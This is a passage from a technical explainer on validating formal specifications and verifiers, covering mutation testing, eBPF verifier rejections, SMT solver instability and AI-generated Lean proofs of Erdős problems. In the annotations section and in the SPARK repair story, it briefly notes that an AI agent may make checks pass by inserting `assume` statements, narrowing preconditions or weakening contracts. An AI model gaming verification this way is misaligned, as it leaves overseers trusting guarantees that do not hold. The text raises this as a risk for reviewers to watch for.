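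If the second is false, the postcondition contradicts itself for some input and no program can pass. For example, a rule that a request for 0 must close the valve at once would conflict with the step limit whenever the valve is more than 5 points open. The team will probably notice, because the checker rejects every program.

If a specification's precondition can never be true, every program passes. In an example from *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026), someone wants to state that every prime above 2 is odd, but writes the hypothesis that $p$ is prime and $p = 4$. No such number exists, so Lean accepts a two-step proof that $p$ is odd.

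A single input that meets the precondition rules out this extreme case, but the precondition may still exclude inputs that matter. If the valve specification required `prev` to be at least 5, the faulty variant would meet even the stronger postcondition, because it only fails when `prev` is below 5. A team should therefore also test the precondition on inputs from the real system, including extremes such as a closed valve. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 189 programming tasks in Lean, describes a similar case. The task is to remove the element at index $k$ from an array, and the precondition $k < size - 1$ wrongly excludes the last element. A test that removes the last of five elements exposes the mistake.

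### Proving that only one output is possible

For a function that should always have one right answer, a team can try to prove that the specification permits only one:

$$\forall x, a, b:\; Pre(x) \wedge Post(x,a) \wedge Post(x,b) \;\Rightarrow\; a = b.$$

The first valve specification fails this test because it permits between 6 and 11 outputs for each pair of inputs. The stronger one passes because it permits only one output, the allowed position nearest the request. This is the request itself if it lies between `lo` and `hi`, and otherwise the nearer end of the range. The proof relies on requests being whole numbers. If the controller accepted a request for 40.5, positions 40 and 41 would be equally near, so the proof would fail, and the team would know to choose a rounding rule.

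A specification that allows only one output can still require the wrong one, and `out = prev` passes this test. The test is also too strict for some tasks, such as route planning, where the program may return any of several equally short routes.

### Changing the code on purpose

In mutation testing, a tester makes small changes to code that the checker accepts, then runs the checker on each altered copy, called a *mutant*. If a mutant behaves differently and still passes, the specification permits behavior that the original code doesn't have. The table shows what a sound and complete checker would do with five mutants of the valve function.

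| Change to the reference code | Range and step limit only | Nearest allowed position |
|---|---|---|
| `prev - 5` becomes `prev - 6` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `prev + 5` becomes `prev + 4` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `request` becomes `100 - request` | Accepts | Rejects |
| The function returns `prev` | Accepts | Rejects |
| The last line becomes `max(min(request, hi), lo)` | Accepts | Accepts |

The third mutant opens the valve when the operator wants it closed, which should alarm anyone reviewing the first specification. The last mutant is harmless because it returns the same outputs as the original. Someone has to separate harmless survivors like this one from those that reveal real gaps in the specification.

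Li and colleagues used mutation to filter their Lean specifications of open-source libraries. They first ran each library on test inputs and required every result to satisfy the specification. Then they altered the library's code and checked whether the specification rejected the changed results. Finally, they used a language model to check for trivial or irrelevant statements. The finished specifications rejected 98.6% of the mutants, but this is weak evidence about the quality of first drafts, because they revised each task until its combined score from mutation and review reached at least 80%.

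Mutation testing can't reveal an error that the code and the specification share. A specification that repeats the code rejects every mutant that behaves differently from the code, so it gets a perfect score even if the code is the faulty valve variant.

### Running the specification on examples

A specification can also be tested without any code, by checking which outputs it accepts for a given input. If the valve is at 3 and the request is for 0, the specification should accept an output of 0 and reject 3 and 8, but the first valve specification accepts all three.

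Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, proposes two scores for a specification: whether it accepts known correct examples, and how often it rejects those examples once their outputs are altered. He calls these soundness and completeness, but Ye and colleagues swap the two terms, so it is safer to describe a specification as "too strict" or "too weak". Specifications with quantifiers often can't be run directly on an example, so Lahiri's method uses symbolic techniques to evaluate them.

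GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that returns the common elements of two arrays. The specification required the result to contain only elements found in both arrays, without duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed this by also requiring every common element to appear in the result. Across the evaluation, the automated scores revealed three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the human labellers had missed.

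Running examples may also catch errors that an AI reviewer overlooks. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites this as a finding of Verus-SpecGym, a benchmark for turning ordinary language into specifications for Rust code.

Examples cover only the cases somebody chose, and their value depends on where the expected outputs come from. If a developer calculates them from the formula, they will agree with it even if the formula is wrong. An engineer who knows the pipe might instead supply an example in which a valve starts at 40, receives a request for 90, and should be no further than 45 after one second. The stronger specification puts the valve at 90 after a fifth of a second, so this example exposes the confusion of seconds and cycles.

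### Proving expected consequences

People can also state facts that should follow from the specification and try to prove them. For the valve, one such fact is that no cycle takes it further from the request:

$$|out - request| \le |prev - request|.$$

This follows from the stronger specification because `prev` is an allowed position, so the nearest allowed position is at least as close as `prev`. It doesn't follow from the first specification, and the faulty variant is a counterexample. The stronger specification also implies that a fully open valve closes within 20 cycles, or 0.4 seconds, and an engineer who expected 20 seconds would object.

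Amazon used this technique for Cedar, a language in which developers write rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the specification as a Lean program of 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 lines for the production code in Rust. The team proved seven properties of the Lean program, including that a request fails if any applicable rule forbids it and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

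Writing the Lean program and attempting the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the part that checks rules for type errors. One made the check run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

Testing found 21 more bugs. Ten came from running the Lean program and the Rust code on the same random inputs and comparing the outputs. The other 11 came from testing properties directly on the Rust code, often in parts such as the parser that have no Lean counterpart. The tests covered far more code than the proofs did, so the totals don't show that testing works better. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed.

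The disagreements revealed mistakes on both sides. In one, the Lean specification rejected a valid form of internet address. In another, the two programs measured the length of a string in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it confused users. A proof about the Lean program alone wouldn't have shown that the developers understood "length" differently.

### Comparing two specifications

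If two people write the specification separately, a solver or proof assistant can look for an input and output on which the two versions disagree. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this idea. For each of its 161 problems, an AI model writes a Lean specification from a description and then has to prove it equivalent to a hidden, human-written one. The hidden specifications are designed to rule out vacuous solutions.

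Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on the CLEVER benchmark and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 human-written specifications. CLEVER's developers reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. An earlier study using automated testing had flagged only 18 entries, 16 of them because the postcondition was too weak. Even for small textbook problems, people can write incorrect specifications despite taking care.

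Equivalence is a demanding test for the AI models as well. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote an arguably valid specification for 78 of the 80 problems whose human specification was sound, but could prove only 65 of them equivalent to the human version. For the other 13, the description allowed more than one defensible reading. When two specifications disagree, the requirement may therefore need clarifying. Two specifications that nothing can satisfy are equivalent, so agreement doesn't prove much if both contain a contradiction.

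The three agents wrote arguably valid specifications for 87.0% to 98.8% of all 161 problems. In tests by Ye and colleagues a year earlier, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification that was neither too strict nor too weak for 52.3% of the tasks. It got both code and specification right for 41.2%. Models have improved, but by less than the gap between these figures. Ye and colleagues gave o3 one attempt and used proofs and tests to compare its answer with a reference. The later figures combine several runs, and the agents themselves judged validity, although Sosso and colleagues inspected the strongest agent's results.

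### Translating the formula back into plain language

Most domain experts can't read a formal specification, but they can review an accurate translation into plain English. The valve's specification might be translated as "Each time the function runs, the valve moves to the position nearest the request, by at most 5 points." A pipe engineer may well ask how often the function runs, which the specification doesn't state.

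The translator shouldn't see the original requirement, because it might then repeat what the author meant instead of describing the formal specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two AI models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares the translation with the requirement. For a function meant to remove the first element of an array, the first model correctly reported that the specification kept everything except the last element, and the second spotted the difference. Dafny's verifier had accepted this specification, as it did all 182 mismatched examples in the Dafny part of the test.

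Amster and colleagues scored each method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of wrong ones it caught. Across four formal languages, the two-step method scored 87.9% to 93.1%. A single model that saw both texts scored 79.6% to 84.0%. Giving it a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors raised that range to 83.0% to 88.9%. The two-step score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points when the translator also saw the requirement.

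Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the two-step method caught fewer of the wrong specifications (88.4%) than the single model with the list (95.9%). When the judges were also shown the formula, the benefit was smaller for stronger judges and almost disappeared for the strongest. A team that worries more about missing wrong specifications than about false alarms could run both methods and investigate whenever either one flags a problem.

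### Checking code, specification and description together

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, combined several of these techniques. Their system takes a Dafny program, its specification and a description in English, and accepts them only if six checks pass:

1. Dafny verifies the code against the specification.
2. GPT-4 writes new code from the specification, and tests compare it with the original code.
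3. GPT-4 writes a new specification from the description, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the original.
4. GPT-4 writes new code from the description, and tests compare it with the original code.
5. GPT-4 writes a new description from the specification and compares it with the original.
6. GPT-4 does the same from the code.

Clover accepted 45 of 60 small, correct textbook programs when allowed one attempt at each check, and 52 (87%) when allowed up to ten. It rejected all 240 deliberately faulty versions. In a separate collection of 50 programs, 33 were within its scope. Clover rejected nine of those 33, and six of the nine turned out to be wrong.

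The third check caught the most faults, probably because Dafny does the comparison. GPT-4 judged descriptions leniently and often overlooked missing information. The checks also require a description that determines a unique output for every input, and few real requirements are that precise.

Each faulty version changed one or two of the code, the specification and the description. Sun and colleagues left out versions that changed all three, because the result would be either nonsense or a correct version of some other program, such as a valve controller that allows 5 points per cycle.

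### One model for the code, the specification and the proof

Suppose one model confuses seconds with cycles and then writes the code, the stronger valve specification, the proof and a description. Some input still meets the precondition, the output is unique, every mutant that behaves differently violates the specification, and the model's own examples agree with it. Clover's checks could also all pass despite this error.

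There is also evidence that models copy errors from code into specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect C programs. Only about a quarter of the programs got a specification that was well formed and consistent with the requirement. In most other cases verification failed, which at least gives a warning. But when the verifier accepted an incorrect program, the reason was more often that the specification repeated the code's error than that it was merely too weak.

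Hiding the code from the specification's author seems to do little harm. Ye and colleagues found that showing models the correct code barely improved their specifications and sometimes made them worse. They also require the final proof to use a specification the model hasn't seen, so that it can't make the proof trivial by writing the same thing twice.

The evidence for using a second model is more indirect. Where Claude's first specifications in the CLEVER audit differed from a defensible human version, they were stricter in 15 cases and weaker in one. GPT-5.4's were stricter in four and weaker in 12. Comparing specifications from both models could therefore expose choices that could be missed with only one model. However, Sosso and colleagues measured differences between readings, so their figures don't show how often one model catches another's mistake. If both models receive the same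 wrong sentence, comparing their specifications won't reveal the error.

Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right, and describes a tool, TiCoder, that asks the user simple questions. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks whether a proposed output is correct. For a function that finds the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without the tool and 84% with it. The study was small, used benchmark problems and measured judgments of code, so its results may not carry over to formal specifications of large systems.

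## When correct code is rejected

A stronger specification rules out more faulty programs, but it also gives the checker more to prove. Eventually the checker rejects a program that meets the specification, and someone has to decide what to do with it.

### Why some correct programs must fail

Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. Take any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property. For the valve specification, the argument takes four steps:

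1. Suppose a procedure D always stops and correctly reports whether a valve function meets the specification, which requires the function to return a position.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Write a function that first runs M on w, throws away the result, and then runs the reference valve code.
3. If M halts on w, this function behaves like the reference code and meets the specification. If M runs forever, the function never returns a position and violates it.
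4. D's answer about the function therefore reveals whether M halts on w. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so D can't exist.

If the specification permitted a function that never returns, the same argument would work with a function that runs M and then returns 200.

A sound checker that always stops must reject infinitely many correct programs. If it rejected only finitely many, its developers could add them to a list of exceptions. The checker would then always stop and accept exactly the correct programs, which no checker can do.

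We can't tell from the theorem which programs those are. It doesn't apply to code without loops, such as the valve function, where a computer can try every input. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state, but a single kilobyte has $2^{8192}$ of them. In practice, most rejections come from shortcuts the checker's developers took to keep it small or fast.

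Requiring a proof makes the checker's job easy, but the generator then has to find the proof, and sometimes none exists. Suppose a logic proved nothing false and contained a proof for every program that runs forever. We could then find out whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, because eventually either the program would stop or we would find a proof that it never does. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So in any logic that proves nothing false, some programs that run forever have no proof that they do.

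People rarely write correct programs that can't be proved correct, since they usually have a reason to think their code works, and that reason can become a proof. The more common obstacle is running out of attempts or money before finding the proof. This happened to every model on the two PTX kernels that LARK couldn't verify. Zhang and colleagues traced both failures to a proof about a loop of 16 or 26 matrix operations.

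### Two analyses of the valve

The simplest automatic analysis records only a lowest and a highest value for each variable. A more precise one also records bounds on the differences between variables. For the reference valve code, with `prev` and `request` between 0 and 100, they produce these results:

| Expression | Range | Difference from `prev` |
|---|---|---|
| `lo` | 0 to 95 | −5 to 0 |
| `hi` | 5 to 100 | 0 to 5 |
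| `max(request, lo)` | 0 to 100 | at least −5 |
| `out` | 0 to 100 | −5 to 5 |

The ranges prove that the output lies between 0 and 100. They can't prove the limit of 5 per cycle, because they only bound `out - prev` between −100 and 100, which allows `prev` to be 0 when `out` is 100. The differences prove the limit directly, but they take more space. For 100 variables, the ranges require 200 numbers, and the differences require another 9,900, one for each ordered pair.

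The Linux kernel rejects correct programs for the same reason. Its eBPF mechanism lets users load small programs into the running kernel, and an analyser called the *verifier* checks each one first. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program with an 800-byte buffer. The program writes a record of $u$ bytes at the start and then a second record of at most $800-u$ bytes right after it, so it can't write past the end. The verifier tracks only that $u$ and $800-u$ each lie between 0 and 800. It adds the two upper limits, gets 1,600, and rejects the program. According to Cai and colleagues, analyses that relate variables to each other are too slow and too large for the kernel.

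### What to do after a rejection

A developer should first find out whether the rejection is false. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections from forum questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's own tests. The program had a bug in 191 of them. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct and the problem was in the compiler, the environment or the verifier. That percentage isn't the verifier's false-rejection rate, because the sample consists of cases that somebody thought worth reporting or testing. Still, the results suggest that a developer should suspect the code first. The error messages don't help much, since a single message covered nine different causes.

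The easiest response to a rejection is to resubmit, either by asking the generator for another version or by running the checker again with more time. This is harmless if the checker is sound, but if it is unsound, each attempt is another chance for it to accept a faulty program. If that happens once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 independent attempts is almost 10%.

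**Rewriting the code** can take far more work. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 changes that developers made to safe eBPF programs only to satisfy the verifier. The most common change, with 27 cases, was breaking up or simplifying a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a cache for web data, needed two programs but had to write seven. They also had to limit the size of the data BMC could handle.

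A rewrite can also weaken the guarantee without anyone noticing. Someone might restructure the valve function to suit the range analysis:

```
step = min(max(request - prev, -5), 5)
out  = min(max(prev + step, 0), 100)
```

The analysis can now prove that `step` lies between −5 and 5 and that `out` lies between 0 and 100. If the team changes the specification to these two statements, the code passes. But the new specification doesn't connect `step` to the valve's movement, so a function that computed `step` and then returned `request` would also pass.

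Annotations, such as loop invariants, give the checker facts that it couldn't find itself. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, presents a set of tools that verifies annotated eBPF programs in C, compiles them to annotated bytecode, and checks the result with a small proof checker. Somebody has to write the annotations and update them whenever the code changes. An incorrect invariant does no harm, because the checker has to prove it before using it. But an `assume` statement or a narrower precondition can let faulty code through, and an AI agent told to make the check pass may try either.

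**Strengthening the checker** helps every later program, but adds code that people have to trust. Sun (2025) proposed a set of Linux patches, *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, that make the kernel send a formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel when a check fails. That program uses an SMT solver to search for a proof, which the kernel then checks. With the patches, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected, and even the largest proof, at 8.4 MB, took no more than about three seconds to check. The kernel developer Starovoitov (2025) replied that many of the failures he had looked at were similar, so the 512 programs may represent few distinct problems.

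When Cai and colleagues formalised the new proof checker, about 5,000 lines of C, they found 13 bugs. Some rules were mathematically wrong, and some steps accepted whatever conclusion the proof stated. They could use a forged certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check. An attempt to reduce false rejections had made false acceptances possible. Their replacement, Keel, has a soundness proof in Lean. On their test set, it accepts every certificate the old checker accepted except the forged ones, as well as 16 valid ones the old checker rejected. It is also 1.3 times as fast. They kept the extra precision without giving up soundness, but they had to verify the checker to do it.

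**Narrowing the language** means forbidding constructs that the checker handles badly. This reduces false rejections within the permitted subset, but programmers can't use anything outside it.

**Sending the case to a human** takes an expert's time, and the cases that arrive are the hardest. The guarantee for an approved exception is only as good as the review. If the reviewer gets used to blaming the checker, real bugs will pass; in the sample by Zheng and colleagues, blaming the checker would have been wrong four times out of five. The approval should apply to one exact version of the code, and the team should record it as an exception, not an acceptance.

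When a trusted older version exists, the team can also keep using that and lose only the improvement.

### What restricted languages cost

The eBPF verifier imposes some of the strictest limits in everyday use. It follows every path through a program and gives up after processing a million instructions, but it can waste much of this budget on paths that can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register that must contain 15. The verifier stores this fact as a pattern of bits, and separately stores the range 0 to 15. At a branch for values up to 10, an older version checked only the range and explored the branch. The range and the bit pattern then contradicted each other, so the verifier discarded its information about the register, after which harmless code could look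 unsafe.

Such contradictions affected Linux for more than three years. In one incident, the verifier rejected valid programs from the networking software Cilium after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its connections. A checker that runs whenever a system starts can therefore cause an outage by rejecting code that worked before the restart. Vishwanathan and colleagues' fix detects the contradiction and skips the impossible path, with an average overhead of 1.48%.

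These restrictions don't ensure that the verifier is sound. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had comprehensively examined the verifier's soundness, partly because the code changes with every kernel release. Researchers have since proved its arithmetic and branching rules sound for kernel versions up to 7.1-rc1, but those proofs leave much of the verifier uncovered.

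Jia and colleagues drop the verifier in their system, Rex. Programmers write kernel extensions in safe Rust, and the Rust compiler checks memory safety. Rex uses timers and stack checks to handle endless loops and stack overflow at run time. Jia and colleagues report no performance loss compared with eBPF, but the trusted base now includes the Rust compiler and the library that connects extensions to the kernel.

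Safe Rust rejects correct programs too. For example, its ownership rules exclude a list whose elements point both forwards and backwards through ordinary references. Programmers can write such code in an `unsafe` block, where they take responsibility for some of the checks. According to slides by Lean's developers, unsafe code accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem. A team that accepts AI-written Rust because it compiles should either forbid the generator from using `unsafe` or require separate evidence for each `unsafe` block.

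SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, restricts features that make proofs difficult, such as several pointers to the same changeable data. Programmers write contracts and assertions in the code, and a prover tries to show that they hold. A project can exclude a routine from the analysis, which is SPARK's counterpart to `unsafe`. If a proof fails, the assertions can still run as ordinary checks during testing.

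Simulink Code Inspector supports only a subset of the modelling language, so engineers may also have to redesign a correct model. But they learn this early because, according to MathWorks, a compatibility checker examines the model before the inspection starts.

### How often validators raise false alarms

Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett (2011), in *Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM*, tested a validator on seven LLVM optimisations applied one after another. The test programs included the GCC compiler, a Perl interpreter and the database SQLite. The validator confirmed the result for 80% of the functions. Tristan and colleagues counted every alarm as false, for a false-alarm rate of about 20%. After an alarm, their tool keeps the unoptimised function, so the program still works but runs more slowly.

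They also collected the rates for earlier validators:

| What the validator checked | False alarms |
|---|---|
| GCC 2.7, instruction scheduling | 0.01% |
| GCC 2.7, register allocation | 0.1% |
| GCC 2.7, removal of repeated calculations | about 5% |
| GCC 2.7, loop unrolling | 6.3% |
| Soot, a Java optimiser | 2% |
| GCC 4.1, three optimisations | none |

The numbers aren't directly comparable. The validator for GCC 4.1 needed extensive changes to the compiler and couldn't handle functions beyond a few hundred instructions, and the Soot figure may include functions that the optimiser hadn't changed. The numbers still show that the rate depends heavily on what the optimiser does, since reordering instructions is much easier to confirm than restructuring a loop.

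Many of the alarms in the LLVM experiment had simple causes. For instance, when a string's length stays the same throughout a loop, LLVM computes it once before the loop starts. The validator had no rule about string lengths, so it raised an alarm. Adding a rule is easy, but the rule has to be right, because moving the calculation is wrong if the loop changes the string. The 80% also comes with a weaker guarantee than refinement, because the validator covers only runs that end without an error.

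### Proofs that stop working

An SMT solver may prove a formula but fail on an equivalent version of it. Heuristics guide the solver's search, so renaming a variable or reordering the assumptions can change the path it takes. *Mariposa*, a tool that Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues published in 2023, measures this instability by generating many equivalent versions of each query and counting how many the solver completes in time.

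Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran 60,000 versions of queries through the solvers Z3 and cvc5, changing only the order of the assumptions. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the query. The highest rate was 29%, for Z3 on difficult queries from a tool that searches programs for errors. In some cases, the original query took nearly 16 minutes and a reordered version took almost no time.

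None of those queries came from tools like Dafny or Verus. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports much better results for Verus with Mariposa, finding no unstable queries among 363 in one project and five among 1,472 in another. Even low rates matter, because a project normally needs every proof to succeed. If an edit affected all 1,472 queries and each independently had a 0.1% chance of failing, the project would pass about 23% of the time.

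Changing the solver causes larger losses. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, collected queries from projects that people had already verified with Z3. Since Z3 had proved them, almost every failure by another solver is a false rejection. On 4,086 Verus queries that they had set aside for the final test, the success rates were:

| Solver | Within 10 seconds | Within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
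| Z3, when it also has to write a proof | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| cvc5 | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| Sundance | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Alt-Ergo | 77.4% | 82.8% |

Sundance is a solver with 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for Z3, and it produces a proof of every formula it establishes. It would give Verus users a much smaller trusted base, but about one in ten of their existing proofs would need repair. It solved 73.7% of queries from Dafny and only 56.7% of those from F\*, a similar verification language.

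### The SPARK proof that aged

In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes this problem as chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops and sells the SPARK proof tools. Seven years earlier, he had proved some routines that move data between memory buffers. The code hadn't changed and was still correct, but the newest prover could no longer prove it. He knew he could fix this by finding the failing checks, giving the prover more time, and adding assertions to guide it, but he estimated that this would take several days and kept postponing it.

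In 2026, he gave the job to an AI agent, along with the code and his old blog post about the proof. After they discussed the strategy, the agent worked for about an hour and restored the proof. He then asked it to make the proof easier for the prover. The first repaired proof needed the prover's effort level 4 and a limit of 600 seconds per check, and the revised one passed at level 2 with 120 seconds. The extra margin should make the proof less likely to fail after the next update. Most of the agent's time went into running the prover.

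The vendor reported this single success on code that already contained detailed contracts and assertions. Those made the task much easier because the agent could see from the prover's output exactly which line still failed. Anyone who copies the method should compare the contracts before and after, because an agent can also make a proof pass by weakening a contract.

### Will cheap proofs make restrictions unnecessary?

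Many restrictions exist because proofs used to take too much human time. If an AI model can write the missing proof, the checker can accept a wider range of programs without needing a better search method. The eBPF patches already work this way, although a conventional solver writes the proofs. AI has also sped up the writing of some large proofs. The slides by Lean's developers describe a 39,000-line verification of part of Move, a language for smart contracts. It took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. A person still had to come up with the new proof strategies.

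Other restrictions have a different purpose and are still needed when proofs are easy to produce. A language without undefined behaviour gives every program a definite meaning, which a proof requires. A small language keeps its formal semantics short enough to review. If a team permits every feature of C because the model can handle it, the proofs may take little effort, but the trusted base grows. The best candidates for removal are therefore limits that only help the automatic search, such as the eBPF verifier's inability to relate two variables.

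Some kinds of code remain difficult even with a good proof writer.

Computers round floating-point results, so the order of operations matters. In ordinary double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. A checker that requires identical results has to reject many useful reorderings. One that calculates with exact real numbers, like LARK, accepts them but leaves the rounding error unchecked. The alternative is to prove that the error stays within an acceptable limit, but someone has to choose that limit and the generator has to find a much longer proof.

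Two concurrent threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. LARK avoids checking every interleaving by proving that threads never interfere with each other. It refuses any kernel with atomic operations, which threads use to update shared data safely, because its model doesn't cover them. Fast code often relies on these operations, but Zhang and colleagues say they would rather refuse a correct kernel than prove a wrong theorem.

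**Timing.** Most checkers don't include running time in their definition of what a program means. The valve function has 20 milliseconds per cycle, and a proof that its output is correct doesn't show that the output arrives in time. Running time depends on the processor, its caches and whatever else is running. A checker would need a reliable model of all of them, and many processor makers don't publish enough detail to build one.

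Large, old programs rarely have specifications, and they use whatever features their programmers liked. Proof tools may also be too slow for them. Lean's developers concede that generating proof obligations inside proof assistants hasn't scaled, and they are building a new framework, SymM, because verifying a program as large as the Signal messaging protocol would otherwise be too slow. A team could have a model translate old C code into safe Rust or SPARK, but would then have to show that the translation behaves like the original. That comparison doesn't cover undefined behaviour, and users may depend on what the old program happens to do in those cases.

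## Machine-found mathematics accepted by proof checkers, 2024 to 2026

Mathematics avoids several of these difficulties. A theorem doesn't have to meet a deadline or run on a processor, and it doesn't matter how the generator found the proof. The strategy has also gone furthest in mathematics. In November 2026, volunteers certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis one day after its release, although no human had read it.

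### From the Olympiad to 722 manuscripts

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved three, and a geometry program solved the fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Human experts had translated the problems into Lean, and Lean's kernel checked AlphaProof's proofs. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers then marked the solutions under the contest's rules. *Nature* published the paper on this work in November 2025, according to Lean's timeline.

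The human marking was still useful after the kernel's check. The first problem asked for all real numbers $\alpha$ such that $\lfloor\alpha\rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha\rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$ is a multiple of $n$ for every positive integer $n$, where $\lfloor x\rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down. AlphaProof had to find the answer, the even integers, as well as prove it correct. But Lean would also accept "the set of all $\alpha$ with this property" as the answer, with a one-line proof, so a person has to check that the answer does more than restate the problem.

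Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five, but in ordinary language, so people had to grade every line.

Developers then turned to open problems, especially the more than 1,000 questions by Paul Erdős that the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Formal Conjectures, a public collection started by Google DeepMind, has Lean versions of many of them, so a generator can often start with a statement that somebody else wrote.

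In an early case, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found a counterexample to the conjecture in Erdős problem 707 in 2025 and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. While preparing their paper, they discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the question. Lean's kernel had confirmed that the conjecture was false, but it does not check whether a result is new.

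The pace increased in 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI dates the first solution of a "somewhat famous" problem by a language model to May, when OpenAI announced a result on Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI warned the unformalised results could contain errors. For the formalised results, a reader no longer has to check the argument but still has to compare the formal theorem with the manuscript's claim, which is quick for one famous problem but a lot of work for hundreds of obscure ones.

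### Correct proofs of the wrong problem

In November 2025, Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 from its statement in Formal Conjectures. The problem starts with a list of bases $d_1, \dots, d_k$, all at least 3, with

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_k-1} \ge 1.$$

The problem asks whether every sufficiently large number is a sum $a_1 + \dots + a_k$, where each $a_i$ has only the digits 0 and 1 in base $d_i$. The fractions $1/(d_i - 1)$ add up to exactly 1 for bases 3, 4 and 7, and to 13/12 for bases 3, 4 and 5.

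The Lean statement had "= 1" where the comment above it had "≥ 1", so it left out lists like 3, 4, 5. Alexeev, who was running Aristotle, noticed the mismatch, corrected the formula and had Aristotle prove that version too.

A second discrepancy was in the English text. Erdős and three co-authors had published a harder version in 1996, in which the last digit of each $a_i$ must be 0. That version needs an extra condition on the bases, because if they all share a factor, so does every sum. Aristotle had solved the version on the website, which permits a final 1 and turned out to have a simple proof, while the harder conjecture remained open. Mathematicians found the discrepancy by going back to the old papers.

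Erdős Problem 728 asked for infinitely many whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$, with $a$ and $b$ at least some fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of $n$, such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$ and $a+b$ exceeds $n$ by more than $C \log n$. As stated, the problem has a trivial solution, $a = b = n$. Both products then equal $n!\,n!$, and $a+b$ exceeds $n$ by $n$, which is more than $C \log n$ once $n$ is large. Erdős can't have meant to allow this, so the people working on the problem required $a$ and $b$ to be at most $(1-\varepsilon)n$. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved the corrected version with a Lean proof.

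An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement. In both cases, the readers could also compare the statement with what Erdős had written elsewhere or might plausibly have wanted.

A Lean project can have no new axioms or unfinished proofs and still not prove the result its author claims. In 2025, somebody posted a project on the Riemann Hypothesis to the Lean community's chat archive and advertised it as having neither. Reviewers still had to ask what it proved, because an assumption can be part of the theorem itself. "If X holds, then the Riemann Hypothesis is true" may have a valid proof, and X won't appear in the list of axioms.

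### The Riemann Hypothesis: the statement

For a complex number $s$ with real part above 1, the zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given limit can differ from the standard estimate. Before 2026, the best direct evidence for the conjecture was a computer check. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* recounts that Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie where Riemann predicted, which still left infinitely many unchecked.

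The formal version was in Mathlib before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they formalised the theory of the zeta function and stated the hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it is

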